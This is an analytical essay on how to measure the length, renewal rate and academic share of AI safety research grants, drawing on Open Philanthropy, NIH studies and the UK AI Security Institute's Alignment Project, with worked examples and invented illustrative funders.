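Five of Open Philanthropy's grants illustrate the third and fourth steps. They aren't a random sample, so the averages below don't estimate the funder's usual practice. Two went to American universities, one to Yale to study how persuasive language models are and one to the University of California, Santa Barbara, to build a database. Another funded the Jena chemistry benchmark. The other two went to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, for general support, and to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mostly for salaries and other running costs.

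| Recipient | Amount | Stated term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale University | $596,200 | 2 years | $298,100 |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena | $828,979 | 2 years | $414,490 |
| Simon Institute | $1,461,194 | 2 years | $730,597 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $828,049 | None | Unknown |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | $133,402 | None | Unknown |

Two of the five grants, which account for 25% of the money, have no stated term. Both terms are missing because the data come from the short summaries in Open Philanthropy's lists, which break off mid-description. In a real study, a coder should open each grant's page before recording its term as missing.

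The averages depend on what one assumes about the missing terms:

| Treatment of missing terms | Mean term | Mean amount per year | Median amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the two grants | 2.0 years | $481,000 | $414,000 |
| Assume one year | 1.6 years | $481,000 | $414,000 |
| Assume two years | 2.0 years | $385,000 | $414,000 |
| Assume three years | 2.4 years | $353,000 | $298,000 |

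Dropping the two grants with missing terms gives almost the same mean amount per year as assuming that they last one year, but only because they happen to average about $481,000, which is also the yearly average of the other three. The mean term is more sensitive to this choice. It is almost five months shorter when the missing terms are set to one year, and a reader could mistake that for a sign that the funder is in more of a hurry.

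One year might be a good guess for grants with no stated length. All three stated lengths are two years, as are those of two other AI grants in Open Philanthropy's lists, to the Tony Blair Institute and the Center for Responsible Innovation. Perhaps staff mention the length mainly when it is longer than a year. But a grant to build a database might have no fixed end, and a grant for running costs might last until the money runs out. There are too few grants to tell which explanation is right.

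It is best to record missing terms as missing, report how common they are, and repeat the comparison under at least two assumptions about their length. If one funder's grants are shorter than another's only when every missing term is assumed to be one year, the difference mostly reflects how the two funders write their descriptions. General support grants should have their own category, because their terms are often missing for a different reason than those of project grants.

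### Averages that can mislead

Because most grants last a whole number of years, the median length can change sharply after a small shift in the mix of grants and not at all after a larger one. Suppose a funder cuts the share of its grants that last three years from 60% to 45%, and the rest last one year. The median drops from three years to one, while the mean drops only from 2.2 to 1.9. If the share of three-year grants instead falls from 90% to 60%, the median stays at three years, although the mean falls from 2.8 to 2.2. Reporting the share of grants at each length is better than reporting either average. For amounts, the median is usually more informative because a few very large grants can dominate the mean.

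Average grant length also depends on whether every grant or every dollar counts equally. If a funder makes nine one-year grants of $50,000 each and one five-year grant of $1.35 million, the average grant lasts 1.4 years, but the average dollar is in a grant that lasts 4.0 years. The first figure better describes how the funder treats applicants, while the second is a better guide to how much money it has put into work that might finish after advanced AI arrives. In this example, though, the second figure depends almost entirely on the decision to make the five-year grant.

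Counting active grants rather than new ones causes *length bias*, which means that long grants are overrepresented because they stay on the list for longer. Suppose a funder starts ten one-year grants and ten three-year grants every year. Its new grants average 2.0 years. After a few years, though, it has ten one-year grants and thirty three-year grants running at any time, and these average 2.5 years:

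(10 × 1 + 30 × 3) / 40 = 2.5

If a second funder with the same policy published its new grants instead, it would appear to make shorter ones. Counting each yearly row in NIH's bulk data as a separate grant creates the same bias, because a three-year project has three rows. Counting each grant once, in the year the funder made it, solves this.

Actual terms are hard to measure for recent grants because many of them haven't ended yet. If the funder above started its twenty grants in January 2024, only the one-year grants would have finished by late 2026. The finished grants would average one year, half the true figure. Someone who compared them with the finished grants from 2015 would conclude that the funder had become much less patient just as forecasters were expecting advanced AI sooner, even though its policy hadn't changed.

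No-cost extensions bias the comparison in the same direction. Suppose an agency always awards three-year grants, and 40% of its recipients eventually take an extra year. In a database that overwrites end dates, the old grants will average 3.4 years and the new ones 3.0. Extensions also distort the yearly amount. A $450,000 grant falls from $150,000 to $112,500 a year when its recipient extends it from three years to four, even though the funder spends the same amount.

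Promised terms avoid both problems, so they are the right measure for changes over time. If only actual terms are available, analysts can leave out the years in which many grants are still running, or use survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In the 2024 example, survival analysis would treat the ten unfinished grants as having lasted at least two and a half years, rather than ignoring them.

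### A baseline from American universities

A three-year grant is informative only if three years is unusual for that kind of recipient. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) provides a general baseline for universities. It uses Dimensions, a database that combines the public records of many funders, to examine 222,041 grants from US funders to about 150 of the largest American research universities between 2000 and 2012. The median grant size was $300,000, and the median length was three years.

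Grants of more than six years were extremely rare. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants in the sample were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. The sample leaves out grants longer than ten years or larger than $2 million, but small, long grants were probably uncommon among those too.

Three years is therefore an ordinary length for a university grant and needs no explanation in terms of AI. A one-year or seven-year award to a professor would be more surprising. But the baseline covers all fields of science, ends well before most AI safety funders existed, and doesn't include independent researchers. Myers and Tham also measured length after the fact, which is why they stopped at 2012. Their three-year figure is therefore closer to how long grants actually lasted than to how long funders first promised, and the typical promised length may have been somewhat shorter.

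Myers and Tham found that longer grants were also larger, with each extra year going with about $500,000 more in total and $40,000 more per year. These numbers seem too large for a typical grant. A $300,000 grant over three years pays $100,000 a year. Adding a fourth year and $40,000 to the yearly rate would bring the total to $560,000, an increase of only $260,000. The same two changes would add $500,000 only to a three-year grant of about $1 million. Large grants therefore probably have a lot of influence on the averages, and an extra year would not add $500,000 to every grant.

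Grant size and length rise together, so they are not independent evidence about a funder. If a funder's grants are both long and large, the reason may only be that it supports big laboratories. Dividing the amount by the length removes much of the connection but not all, because longer grants also paid more per year.

### What professors would do with more time

The records don't show whether length itself matters, because long grants usually come with more money and go to different people. Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of length by asking professors about imaginary grants. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed 131,672 professors at the same group of universities. About 3.3% completed the survey, and 4,175 respondents were professors who did at least some research. Respondents and non-respondents differed only slightly in their universities' funding and not significantly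 in their own publications and grants. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the incentives and reminders to correct for who chose to answer.

In the first experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant that could pay for any research project, with a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between two and ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: taking more risk, working faster, moving into less familiar areas, expanding current projects, or making results more accurate. Because the amount and length were random, professors with large laboratories were no more likely than others to get a long grant.

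On average, 36% of professors chose speed. The estimates imply that doubling a grant's length reduced that share by about four percentage points, and doubling its amount reduced it by about two. These figures measure priorities, not output. Each professor had to pick two options, so some may have dropped speed because another option became more attractive, not because they intended to work more slowly.

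Grant length had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, but the effect differed between professors with tenure (a permanent job) and those without. Doubling the length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. People who face a tenure decision in three years may not be able to take advantage of a seven-year grant. Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects, and weaker evidence suggested that they made professors less likely to explore new areas. Neither size nor length affected how often professors chose accuracy.

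Myers and Tham consider all these effects small. A realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's size or length would shift the probability that a professor chooses a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. So a funder that expects advanced AI soon would gain little speed by giving professors three years instead of six. It could still prefer three years because it wants to be able to move its money elsewhere.

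The second experiment measured how much money professors would give up for more time. An anonymous donor offered two grants. The first had a random amount and lasted two to five years, and the second lasted six to ten. Professors stated how large the second would have to be for them to like both equally. The donor would pay either grant in full at once, but professors would lose any money left at the end and could not get an extension. An extra year therefore gave them more time to spend the same money without adding to their budget.

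On average the first grant was worth about $782,000 and lasted 3.5 years, while the second lasted eight. Professors wanted about $607,000 for the second, so they gave up roughly $39,000 for each additional year. To get a more general estimate, Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant with amount A and length D is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where γ (gamma) is between zero and one, and a higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. They estimated γ at 0.77. On that estimate, a professor with the average first grant would give up about $57,000, or 7% of it, to have 4.5 years instead of 3.5. Leaving out the professors who were most willing to sacrifice money lowers the figure to as little as $34,000. Myers and Tham summarise the result as roughly $50,000 per year.

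That figure applies to grants more than twice the typical size. The same formula implies that a professor with $300,000 for three years would give up only about $25,000 for a fourth year. Professors valued a given percentage increase in money more than three times as much as the same percentage increase in time.

Myers and Tham divided the professors into five groups using characteristics that should affect the choice, and the average amount a group would give up for another year ranged from about $44,000 to $71,000. Professors put more weight on money if their research was expensive, if they could easily raise funds elsewhere or if they were more comfortable with risk. A funder that changes the length of its grants may therefore attract different applicants, and Myers and Tham think this probably matters more than any change in how a given researcher works.

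The answers are hypothetical, so respondents lost no money if they answered carelessly. The respondents were also professors, most of whom have salaries and other sources of funding. An independent AI safety researcher who relies on a six-month stipend to pay rent might value another year of funding very differently.

If professors care much more about money than time, they have little reason to demand longer grants, and a funder can shorten its grants a little without losing many of them. The length of a professor's grant is then more likely to reflect the funder's preferences or rules than the professor's wishes, but those preferences may not concern AI. Myers and Tham also estimated γ for funders, by treating them as one organisation and inferring its preferences from the grants it made. The result was about 0.4, which means that funders seem much more willing than professors to give less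 money for longer. Myers and Tham suggest that this is because yearly budgets limit funders more than time does. A long grant with a low yearly amount may therefore come from a tight budget rather than from a belief that advanced AI is far away.

The most useful comparison is between grants that pay similar totals to similar recipients over different lengths of time. If one funder gives professors $600,000 to spend within two years and another gives them the same amount to spend within four, the second is accepting later results without buying more research. Comparing $300,000 over two years with $600,000 over four gives weaker evidence of different time horizons, because the second funder may have wanted twice as much work. How readily funders allow no-cost extensions is also useful evidence, because an extension gives the recipient more time but no more money.

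## Measuring renewals and the share of multi-year academic awards

The renewal rate and the share of money in multi-year academic awards are both simple fractions, but deciding what to count in each numerator and denominator takes some care.

### What counts as a renewal

The renewal rate is the share of grants due to expire in a given period that are renewed within a set window around their end date.

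The renewal rate is the share of expiring grants that a funder renews, not the share of renewal applications that succeed. The R01, NIH's main research grant, usually lasts four or five years, after which the researcher can apply to renew it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) puts the success rate of these renewal applications at about 20% a year. The renewal rate could be lower or higher than this success rate. Suppose 100 grants expire and 70 of the recipients apply. If each applies once and 20% succeed, NIH renews 14 grants. If they submit two applications each, on average, and 20% of the 140 succeed, it renews 28.

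The window matters because renewals are often late. Among R01s that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018, Tham and colleagues found a gap of more than 30 days in over 20% of cases. A coder who counted only back-to-back grants would miss all of these renewals. Gaps can also be much longer. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* followed researchers from 2011 to 2021. Among those who had at least one year without an R01, each researcher's longest spell without one averaged 2.4 years in the best-funded quarter of researchers and 3.1 years in the worst-funded quarter. A one-year window would miss any of them who came back with the old project, though those who came back with a different one wouldn't count as renewed anyway.

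The window should also include time before the end date, since funders sometimes make the next grant early. For small grants, a reasonable window runs from six months before the end date to twelve months after it, as long as the coder uses the same window for every funder.

A second award to the same grantee may add to an existing grant rather than renew it. The Ford Foundation approved $300,000 for GOOD Projects, a charity in Washington, D.C., in August 2024 and another $250,000 in February 2025. The foundation's database lists the second sum as an increase to the first grant, with a single end date in June 2026. In a plain list of payments, this would look like a renewal after six months.

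### Grants that haven't expired yet

A grant with two years left to run has no renewal because it hasn't needed one yet. The table uses the window suggested above and shows ten grants from an invented funder whose list is complete to the end of June 2026.

| Grant | End date | Next grant to the same recipient | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2023 | July 2023, same work | Renewed |
| 2 | December 2023 | None | Not renewed |
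| 3 | December 2023 | October 2023, same work | Renewed early |
| 4 | June 2024 | February 2025, same work | Renewed after a gap |
| 5 | December 2024 | None | Not renewed |
| 6 | December 2024 | March 2025, different project | Not renewed |
| 7 | December 2025 | January 2026, same work | Renewed, window still open |
| 8 | March 2026 | None yet | Undecided |
| 9 | March 2027 | None yet | Not due |
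| 10 | June 2027 | None yet | Not due |

The safest way to calculate the renewal rate is to count only the grants whose renewal window has closed, which are grants 1 to 6. The funder renewed three of them, so the rate is 50%. Dividing the four renewals by all ten grants gives 40%, which is wrong because grants 9 and 10 aren't due for renewal yet.

Grant 7 should be left out even though its result is already known, because grant 8 is equally eligible and its result isn't known. Adding 7 without 8 gives four out of seven, or 57%, which is too high. Counting early results generally overstates the renewal rate, because a renewal is visible as soon as it happens, while a refusal is only certain once the window has closed.

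Counting grants that aren't yet due for renewal as failures to renew would be most misleading for a funder that had just begun to make longer grants. Many of its grants would be far from their end dates, so it would seem to be abandoning recipients it had promised to fund for longer.

Leaving out every open window has a cost, because it discards the most recent decisions, and those are the ones that would reflect recent changes in AI forecasts. Survival analysis can use part of this information. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the months after the end date and asks at each renewal how many grants were still waiting for one:

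1. Eight grants have expired. Within a month of the end date, the funder had renewed three of them (1, 3 and 7), which leaves 5/8, or 62.5%, without a renewal.
2. Grant 8 drops out after three months, because the list ends there.
3. Four grants are still waiting (2, 4, 5 and 6). In the eighth month the funder renews one of the four, so the share without a renewal falls by a quarter, from 62.5% to 46.9%.
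4. There are no more renewals before the twelve months are over, so the estimated renewal rate is 53%.

The method assumes that grant 8 has the same prospects after its third month as the older grants had. That is false if the funder has just changed its policy, and a policy change is what someone looking for a change in the funder's timeline hopes to detect. Calculating the rate separately for grants that expired before and after a given date helps, but ten grants are far too few for that. If the funder had decided one of grants 1 to 6 differently, the simple rate would have been 33% or 67% instead of 50%.

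Studies of NIH researchers handle the problem in similar ways. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 people who received their first major grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. They had data up to 2016 but included no one funded after 2010, so that everyone had time to finish a four- or five-year project and apply for another. They found that 57% won more funding, but this includes grants for entirely new projects, so the renewal rate in the sense used here would be lower. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* reports results for three-year and five-year windows. The longer window gives applicants more time to succeed but excludes more of the recent cases.

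### Renewals and exit grants in grant descriptions

Few funders label their renewals, so a coder usually has to find them in the grant descriptions. Open Philanthropy often links a grant to an earlier one with a phrase such as "This follows our February 2024 support". *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a page on the grant-records site Longterm Wiki, shows how these phrases can link a series of grants. The accelerator, known as ARENA, trains people in machine-learning engineering for alignment work. Its January 2025 grant followed support from July 2024, which according to Longterm Wiki followed support from November 2023, making three grants in fourteen months. The amount rose from about $318,000 in July to $1,037,000 in January, but neither description gives a term, so the programme may have grown or the later grant may cover more time.

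The phrase shows only that there was an earlier grant, so for a project grant the coder still has to check that the work is the same. Renewals are easier to identify for general support, where there is no project to change, but recipients can change their names or legal status. Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality* reproduces the record of a two-year, $510,000 Open Philanthropy grant to a summer school that had recently become independent of the Center for Applied Rationality. Open Philanthropy counted the grant as following its support from May 2017. If the earlier money went to the parent organisation, a computer search for matching recipient names would miss the connection.

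The words "exit grant" mark a planned end to funding, as in Open Philanthropy's grant of $582,000 to FABRIC for about a year. FABRIC, based in Czechia, runs camps where talented young people discuss rationality. It had also received $1,436,000 from Open Philanthropy over two years, or $718,000 a year, so the exit grant paid about 19% less per year. If the two-year grant was the one made in February 2024, it ran until about February 2026, and a count of renewals that starts only at the end date would miss an exit grant made much earlier.

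FABRIC's exit grant fits the definition of a renewal, since the same recipient got new money to continue the same work. But with an exit grant, the funder also announces that it doesn't plan another. Counting exit grants as ordinary renewals keeps the renewal rate high while the funder is leaving, and counting them as refusals omits a year of support. Exit grants should therefore have their own code, and the report should give the rate both ways. For example, if ten grants expire and lead to five ordinary renewals, two exit grants and three endings, the rate is 70% if exit grants count as renewals and 50% if they don't.

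When an exit grant runs out, the coder should leave it out of the denominator, because the funder decided against renewal when it awarded that grant. The coder should use the award date as the date of the decision. For FABRIC, the award may have come a year or more before the money ran out, long enough for forecasts of advanced AI to have changed a great deal.

Exit grants can also distort the average length of a funder's grants, because a funder that gives several recipients a final year of support will appear to be making shorter grants. Open Philanthropy's exit grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, was $1,866,559 for about one year. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates it to October 2023, six months after the previous award. Some exit grants are longer, such as the two-year grant of $69,900 that Open Philanthropy gave Crate Free USA, an animal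 welfare group. Open Philanthropy lists no term for its $423,500 exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation for AI policy work.

### Why a funder might not renew

A funder that came to expect transformative AI much sooner might well stop supporting camps for teenagers, who would need years to become useful researchers. FABRIC's exit grant is consistent with that, but Open Philanthropy gave no reason for it in the grant description, and other explanations are plausible.

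Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, once decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It explained that each area took its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It told the affected recipients that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work," and it planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas. None of these statements concerns when advanced AI will arrive. Exits also aren't always permanent. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, later wrote that Good Ventures was open again to work on whether AI systems have moral status, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

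In another case the funder had lost interest in a subject. Open Philanthropy gave Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, $300,000 for two years in 2016 and then a $150,000 exit grant. It explained that it had paid less attention to science policy than expected and wasn't in a position to evaluate the group's work properly. A reader who saw only the amounts could have taken the smaller final grant for a judgement on the group's results.

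Poor results are a common reason not to renew, and probably the one that funders are least willing to publish. The project may also be finished. A working benchmark doesn't need to be built again, so a low renewal rate for such grants is a sign of success. Another funder may have stepped in, although a new donor in the record doesn't show that it replaced the lost money. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC* lists a 2025 grant of $85,000, about 15% of the exit grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in this field.

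Sometimes the recipient leaves before a grant is renewed, as when a company hires an independent researcher. Slow renewals can cause such departures. Tham and colleagues compared laboratories whose R01 renewal came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose funding was continuous. In laboratories that depended on a single R01, the interruption raised by three percentage points, or about 40%, the chance that a staff member was no longer employed in the United States. One professor they interviewed had lost a technician who found another job before the money came. An independent researcher on a six-month stipend has even less reason to wait for a renewal.

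These all look the same in a grant list, so a fall in the renewal rate is best treated as a reason to look at the individual cases. A coder can record a reason where the funder or recipient has published one, and "unknown" everywhere else. If most of the new non-renewals are unknown, little can be inferred from the fall.

### Combining length and renewal

Suppose every grant lasts *D* years and the funder renews each one with the same probability *r*. A recipient gets *D* years for certain, another *D* years with probability *r*, another with probability *r*², and so on. The expected total is

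D + rD + r²D + … = D / (1 − r)

A funder that makes shorter grants can still support its recipients for longer on average if it renews them more often. If a funder makes one-year grants and renews them 80% of the time, the expected total is 1 / 0.2, or five years. If another makes three-year grants and renews them 20% of the time, the expected total is 3 / 0.8, or 3.75 years.

The two arrangements still aren't equivalent for the recipient. With one-year grants, the chance of getting at least three years of support is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, while the three-year grant guarantees it. That guarantee would matter to a professor deciding whether to take on a doctoral student. *D* and the expected total also measure different things when used to infer a timeline. A funder that expects advanced AI in three years could renew 80% of its one-year grants until then. The high renewal rate would show that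 it liked the work, even though the one-year term left it free to stop funding after any year.

The formula is very sensitive when *r* is high. If a funder renews eight out of ten one-year grants, the expected total is five years, but one more renewal doubles it to ten. Publishing *D* and *r* separately, with the number of expired grants, is better than publishing only the result.

In practice, *r* isn't constant. Haggerty and Fenton plot how many of an earlier group of researchers, who received their first major grant between 1986 and 2003, stayed in the pool of NIH applicants. About 32% had dropped out after five years, and about half remained after fifteen. If the same fraction had dropped out in every five-year period, only 31% would have remained. The steepest losses came in the fifth year, when the first grant typically ended, and people who got past that point tended to stay.

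A renewal rate based only on first grants can badly understate how long a funder supports its recipients. If half of a funder's new recipients have a 90% chance of renewal each year and half have a 50% chance, the first group can expect ten years of support and the second two, an average of six. The funder renews 70% of first grants, and putting 70% into the formula gives only 3.3 years. If the coder also includes later grants, recipients with the 90% chance appear more often. The renewal rate then rises to 83% once the programme has run for long enough, and the formula gives the correct six years.

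Funders can also combine long grants with high renewal rates. One NIH programme, the R35, extended funding from four years to five and freed researchers from fixed project aims. *From improvised to intentional* associates it with a renewal rate of nearly 80%. The formula would then give about 25 years of funding, most of a career, though that figure should not be taken literally.

Staged funding builds renewal decisions into a single award. If a three-year award has a review after each of the first two years and 80% of recipients pass each one, its expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64, or 2.44 years. A recipient of one-year grants with an 80% renewal rate can expect the same total over three years, but the funders' lists would show a three-year grant in the first case and a one-year grant in the second. In practice, ARIA, a British research agency, divides projects into phases, and Schmidt Sciences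 reviews some awards yearly.

Still, the recipient of a staged award usually doesn't have to compete with new applicants, and the funder has to give a reason for stopping an award it announced. Passing a review is therefore probably more likely than winning a renewal. If the chance of passing each review is 95%, the three-year award would last 2.85 years on average, close to what the funder promised. To compare staged awards with a series of short grants, the coder needs to know how often the funder has stopped a staged award. If it never has, the reviews may be little more than annual reports.

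### Which awards count as multi-year and academic

The share of multi-year academic awards (the "academic share") depends on how long an award must last to count as multi-year and which recipients count as academic.

The minimum length that counts as multi-year can decide the result. Two of the five Open Philanthropy grants coded earlier, to Yale and to Jena, went to universities for two years. The academic share of the money is therefore 37% with a two-year cut-off and zero with a three-year one. The typical grant to a large American research university lasts three years, so the three-year cut-off is better at picking out ordinary academic funding. The two-year cut-off also includes projects that pay for a single postdoctoral researcher. Because several of Coefficient Giving's academic awards last exactly two years, any comparison that includes this funder should use both cut-offs.

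Deciding which awards are academic is harder, because some university groups receive money through a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that accepts and manages funds for another group's project. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $500,000 over two years for its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley. Because the initiative isn't a university, the grant would count towards the academic share only if awards were classified by where the work is done rather than by recipient.

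A grant to an outside non-profit for work at a university can reasonably be counted as academic or not, depending on the question. If the question is whether the funder values academic research, the place of work matters. If the question is whether the funder will wait for a university to hire people, the route the money takes matters more, since a non-profit may be able to pay an engineer without going through the university's process. The share can be calculated with a narrow definition that covers only money paid directly to universities, and again with a broad one that adds sponsored work at universities. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the funder wants academic research without university administration.

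One project can also look like several when its funding goes through different sponsors. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* describes three grants, totaling $408,971, to three non-profits for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models know facts about their own situation. These grants count as one project, and whether it is academic depends on where Evans's team worked, not on the sponsors' names.

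General support to a university centre usually doesn't count as multi-year because it often has no stated term. A grant to a centre that has existed for ten years may not count, even if that centre is the most durable academic recipient on the list. The coder can calculate a minimum share that leaves such grants out of the numerator and a maximum share that includes them, keeping their money in the denominator for both.

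### Grants, dollars or funded years

The share also depends on what the coder adds up. These two funders are invented:

| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year academic awards | 2 awards of $1.5 million, 4 years each | 6 awards of $200,000, 2 years each |
| Other grants | 8 grants of $250,000, 1 year each | 4 grants of $700,000, 2 years each |
| Academic share of grants | 20% | 60% |
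| Academic share of dollars | 60% | 30% |
| Academic share of funded years | 50% | 60% |

Funder B's share of academic awards is three times Funder A's when measured by number of grants, but half of Funder A's when measured by dollars. Both figures are correct, but dollars are usually the better choice for judging a funder's timeline, because a funder that expected little from late results would be reluctant to spend most of its money on slow academic work. One or two very large awards can dominate the dollar figure, so the number of academic awards should appear beside it.

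Funded years, the sum of all the grants' lengths, are the least useful of the three. They count a year of a small stipend the same as a year of funding for a large laboratory, and they give extra weight to length, which the analyst has already measured.

Doctoral fellowships make this worse. If Funder A adds ten five-year fellowships worth $50,000 a year each, its academic share of dollars rises from 60% to 73%, but its academic share of funded years rises from 50% to 88%. The fellowships last five years because a doctorate takes about that long, not because of anything the funder believes about AI. But the funder did choose to support doctoral students, so the fellowships belong in the academic share and should be left out only when calculating average grant length. A fellowship that covers only the last two years of a degree also needs a note, since the funder is paying for a student who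 is already trained.

The share can also change over time for reasons unrelated to when the funder expects advanced AI. If a funder gives universities $10 million in multi-year awards every year while its total AI safety budget grows from $20 million to $50 million, the academic share falls from 50% to 20%. The funder has not cut any academic awards, though the falling share could suggest that it has given up on slow research. The extra $30 million may go elsewhere because few professors are working on AI safety.

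## Grant terms at public agencies

Public agencies publish detailed grant terms for applicants before awarding any grants, so most of the available figures are limits or plans. If an agency offers up to £1 million per project, the average project may receive much less, and if it recommends a length of two years, the funded projects may be shorter or longer.

Two British agencies provide the most useful evidence. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the UK's science department funds, makes grants for outside research on AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research in many fields. In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award in an AI safety programme because AI was advancing faster than the agency had expected. Funders rarely announce that they now expect advanced AI sooner, so ARIA's decision is a good opportunity to check whether such a change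 leads to shorter grants.

### American and European baselines

In the United States, a typical university grant lasts three years, and an NIH R01 usually lasts four or five. The European Research Council's main grants to individual researchers last up to five years. The council offers the same terms to archaeologists, so a five-year grant for AI safety work is no evidence that its panels expect transformative AI to take more than five years.

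NSF has also run an AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with money from Open Philanthropy. It is the closest American counterpart to the British programmes. The call sets only upper limits, so comparing grant lengths would require looking up individual awards in NSF's award search.

### How long the Alignment Project's grants last

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do. Governments, companies and philanthropies pay for it jointly.

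UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* makes long-term capital spending ineligible because the institute expects projects to last "for 4 to 6 months only". The typical American university grant is six to nine times as long. The short duration may not mean that the British government's AI experts expect transformative AI so soon that they won't pay for a full year of research.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that four to six months was not a strict limit. The institute recommended that length for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. In the same document, an applicant mentioned a range of 4 to 18 months, so there seems to have been some confusion about the length while applications were open.

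At least one grant is much longer than six months. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced that three of its principal investigators had won two years of funding from the UK's science department to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. The grant pays for five full-time researchers. Since the department also funds UK AISI, this looks like the kind of grant for which UK AISI had recommended four to six months. It shows that a coder shouldn't enter six months for every Alignment Project grant with a missing term, but one grant can't establish an average, especially as research centres have more reason to announce large awards than small ones.

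The Canadian grants also seem to be longer. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each. If they share the whole $1 million, their average length must be at least a year and a half:

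$1,000,000 / (4 × $165,000) ≈ 1.5 years

If any of them receive less than the maximum rate, the average is even longer. Established academics lead at least two of the four. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, names as leaders Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who both hold research chairs under Canada's national AI strategy.

The recommendation of four to six months may reflect the British government's financial year more than expectations about AI. UK AISI planned to announce its decisions in November 2025 and wanted projects to start about two weeks after the recipient signed the agreement. A four-month project that began in early December would end around 31 March, when the financial year ends. The institute also told applicants that projects could start in March 2026 or later if they needed to align with a future financial year. This explanation doesn't fully account for the six-month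 figure, since a six-month project would run into the next financial year, but it is more plausible than the idea that UK AISI expected AI to advance so quickly that a seventh month of work would be worthless.

One applicant asked how the selection board would weigh immediate impact against longer-term transformative effects. UK AISI replied that it would consider both and favoured neither. This is the institute's only direct statement to applicants on the subject, but a public body might well give that answer whatever its staff believed.

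### What the Alignment Project pays and how

The call offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, with the possibility of more. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. With that many applications, the institute could have favoured short projects or long ones, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing the lengths that unsuccessful applicants proposed.

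The announcement puts the total funding available at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's website, says that more than £27 million was awarded to more than 60 projects, so the average is approximate. The median could be much lower if a few projects received close to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the average doesn't reflect a public agency's grants alone.

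The yearly amount is much less certain than the total. A total of £450,000 comes to £225,000 a year if the average project lasts two years, but to a rate of £900,000 a year if it lasts six months. A coder who trusted the cost guidance would therefore record the grants as much shorter, with four times the yearly spending they would have at two years. Both errors would make the funder seem to be acting with great urgency.

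UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* specifies monthly payments in arrears, each subject to reports on agreed milestones. One advance payment is possible in exceptional cases. If a recipient can't complete the project, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

A two-year grant on these terms differs from 24 one-month grants because the monthly check establishes only whether the recipient has done the agreed work, whereas a renewal decision would also consider whether the work was still worth paying for. The promised term is therefore the better measure here, with a note that the committed term may be shorter. The actual term should be close to the promised one, because recipients have to finish within the agreed period and warn the institute about delays. NSF, by contrast,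 lets universities extend their own grants by up to a year.

The programme also makes some allowance for how universities work. When researchers asked how they could hire anyone for projects that were supposed to start within weeks, UK AISI told them to include recruitment time in their plans. It was also willing to delay the start for new faculty members. It would pay for doctoral students to work on a project but not for a full four-year doctorate, though a university could combine the grant with other money to cover the rest.

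The academic share is still unknown. Universities, non-profits and companies could all apply, and the institute usually paired independent researchers with an organisation that would receive the money for them. The announcement describes three projects in detail. Two belong to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and the third to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI chose those three to illustrate the range of its grants, so they aren't a representative sample. Its full list of recipients would give the academic share of grants. Calculating the share of money in multi-year academic awards would also require each grant's amount and length.

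It is also too early to calculate a renewal rate, because a two-year grant that started in early 2026 won't expire until early 2028. UK AISI told applicants that additional funding might be available but wasn't guaranteed.

The institute promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It now says on the programme's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants, so there are no second-round terms to compare with the first. It gives no reason, and a change in its budget or priorities would explain this as well as a change in when it expects advanced AI.

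### Smaller grants from UK AISI

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports research on how AI could disrupt systems such as hospitals, financial markets and electricity grids. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each and a total of about £4 million. Twenty awards of £200,000 would total exactly £4 million, so either every project received the maximum or the reported total is the most the institute could have spent, and £200,000 may not be the average award.

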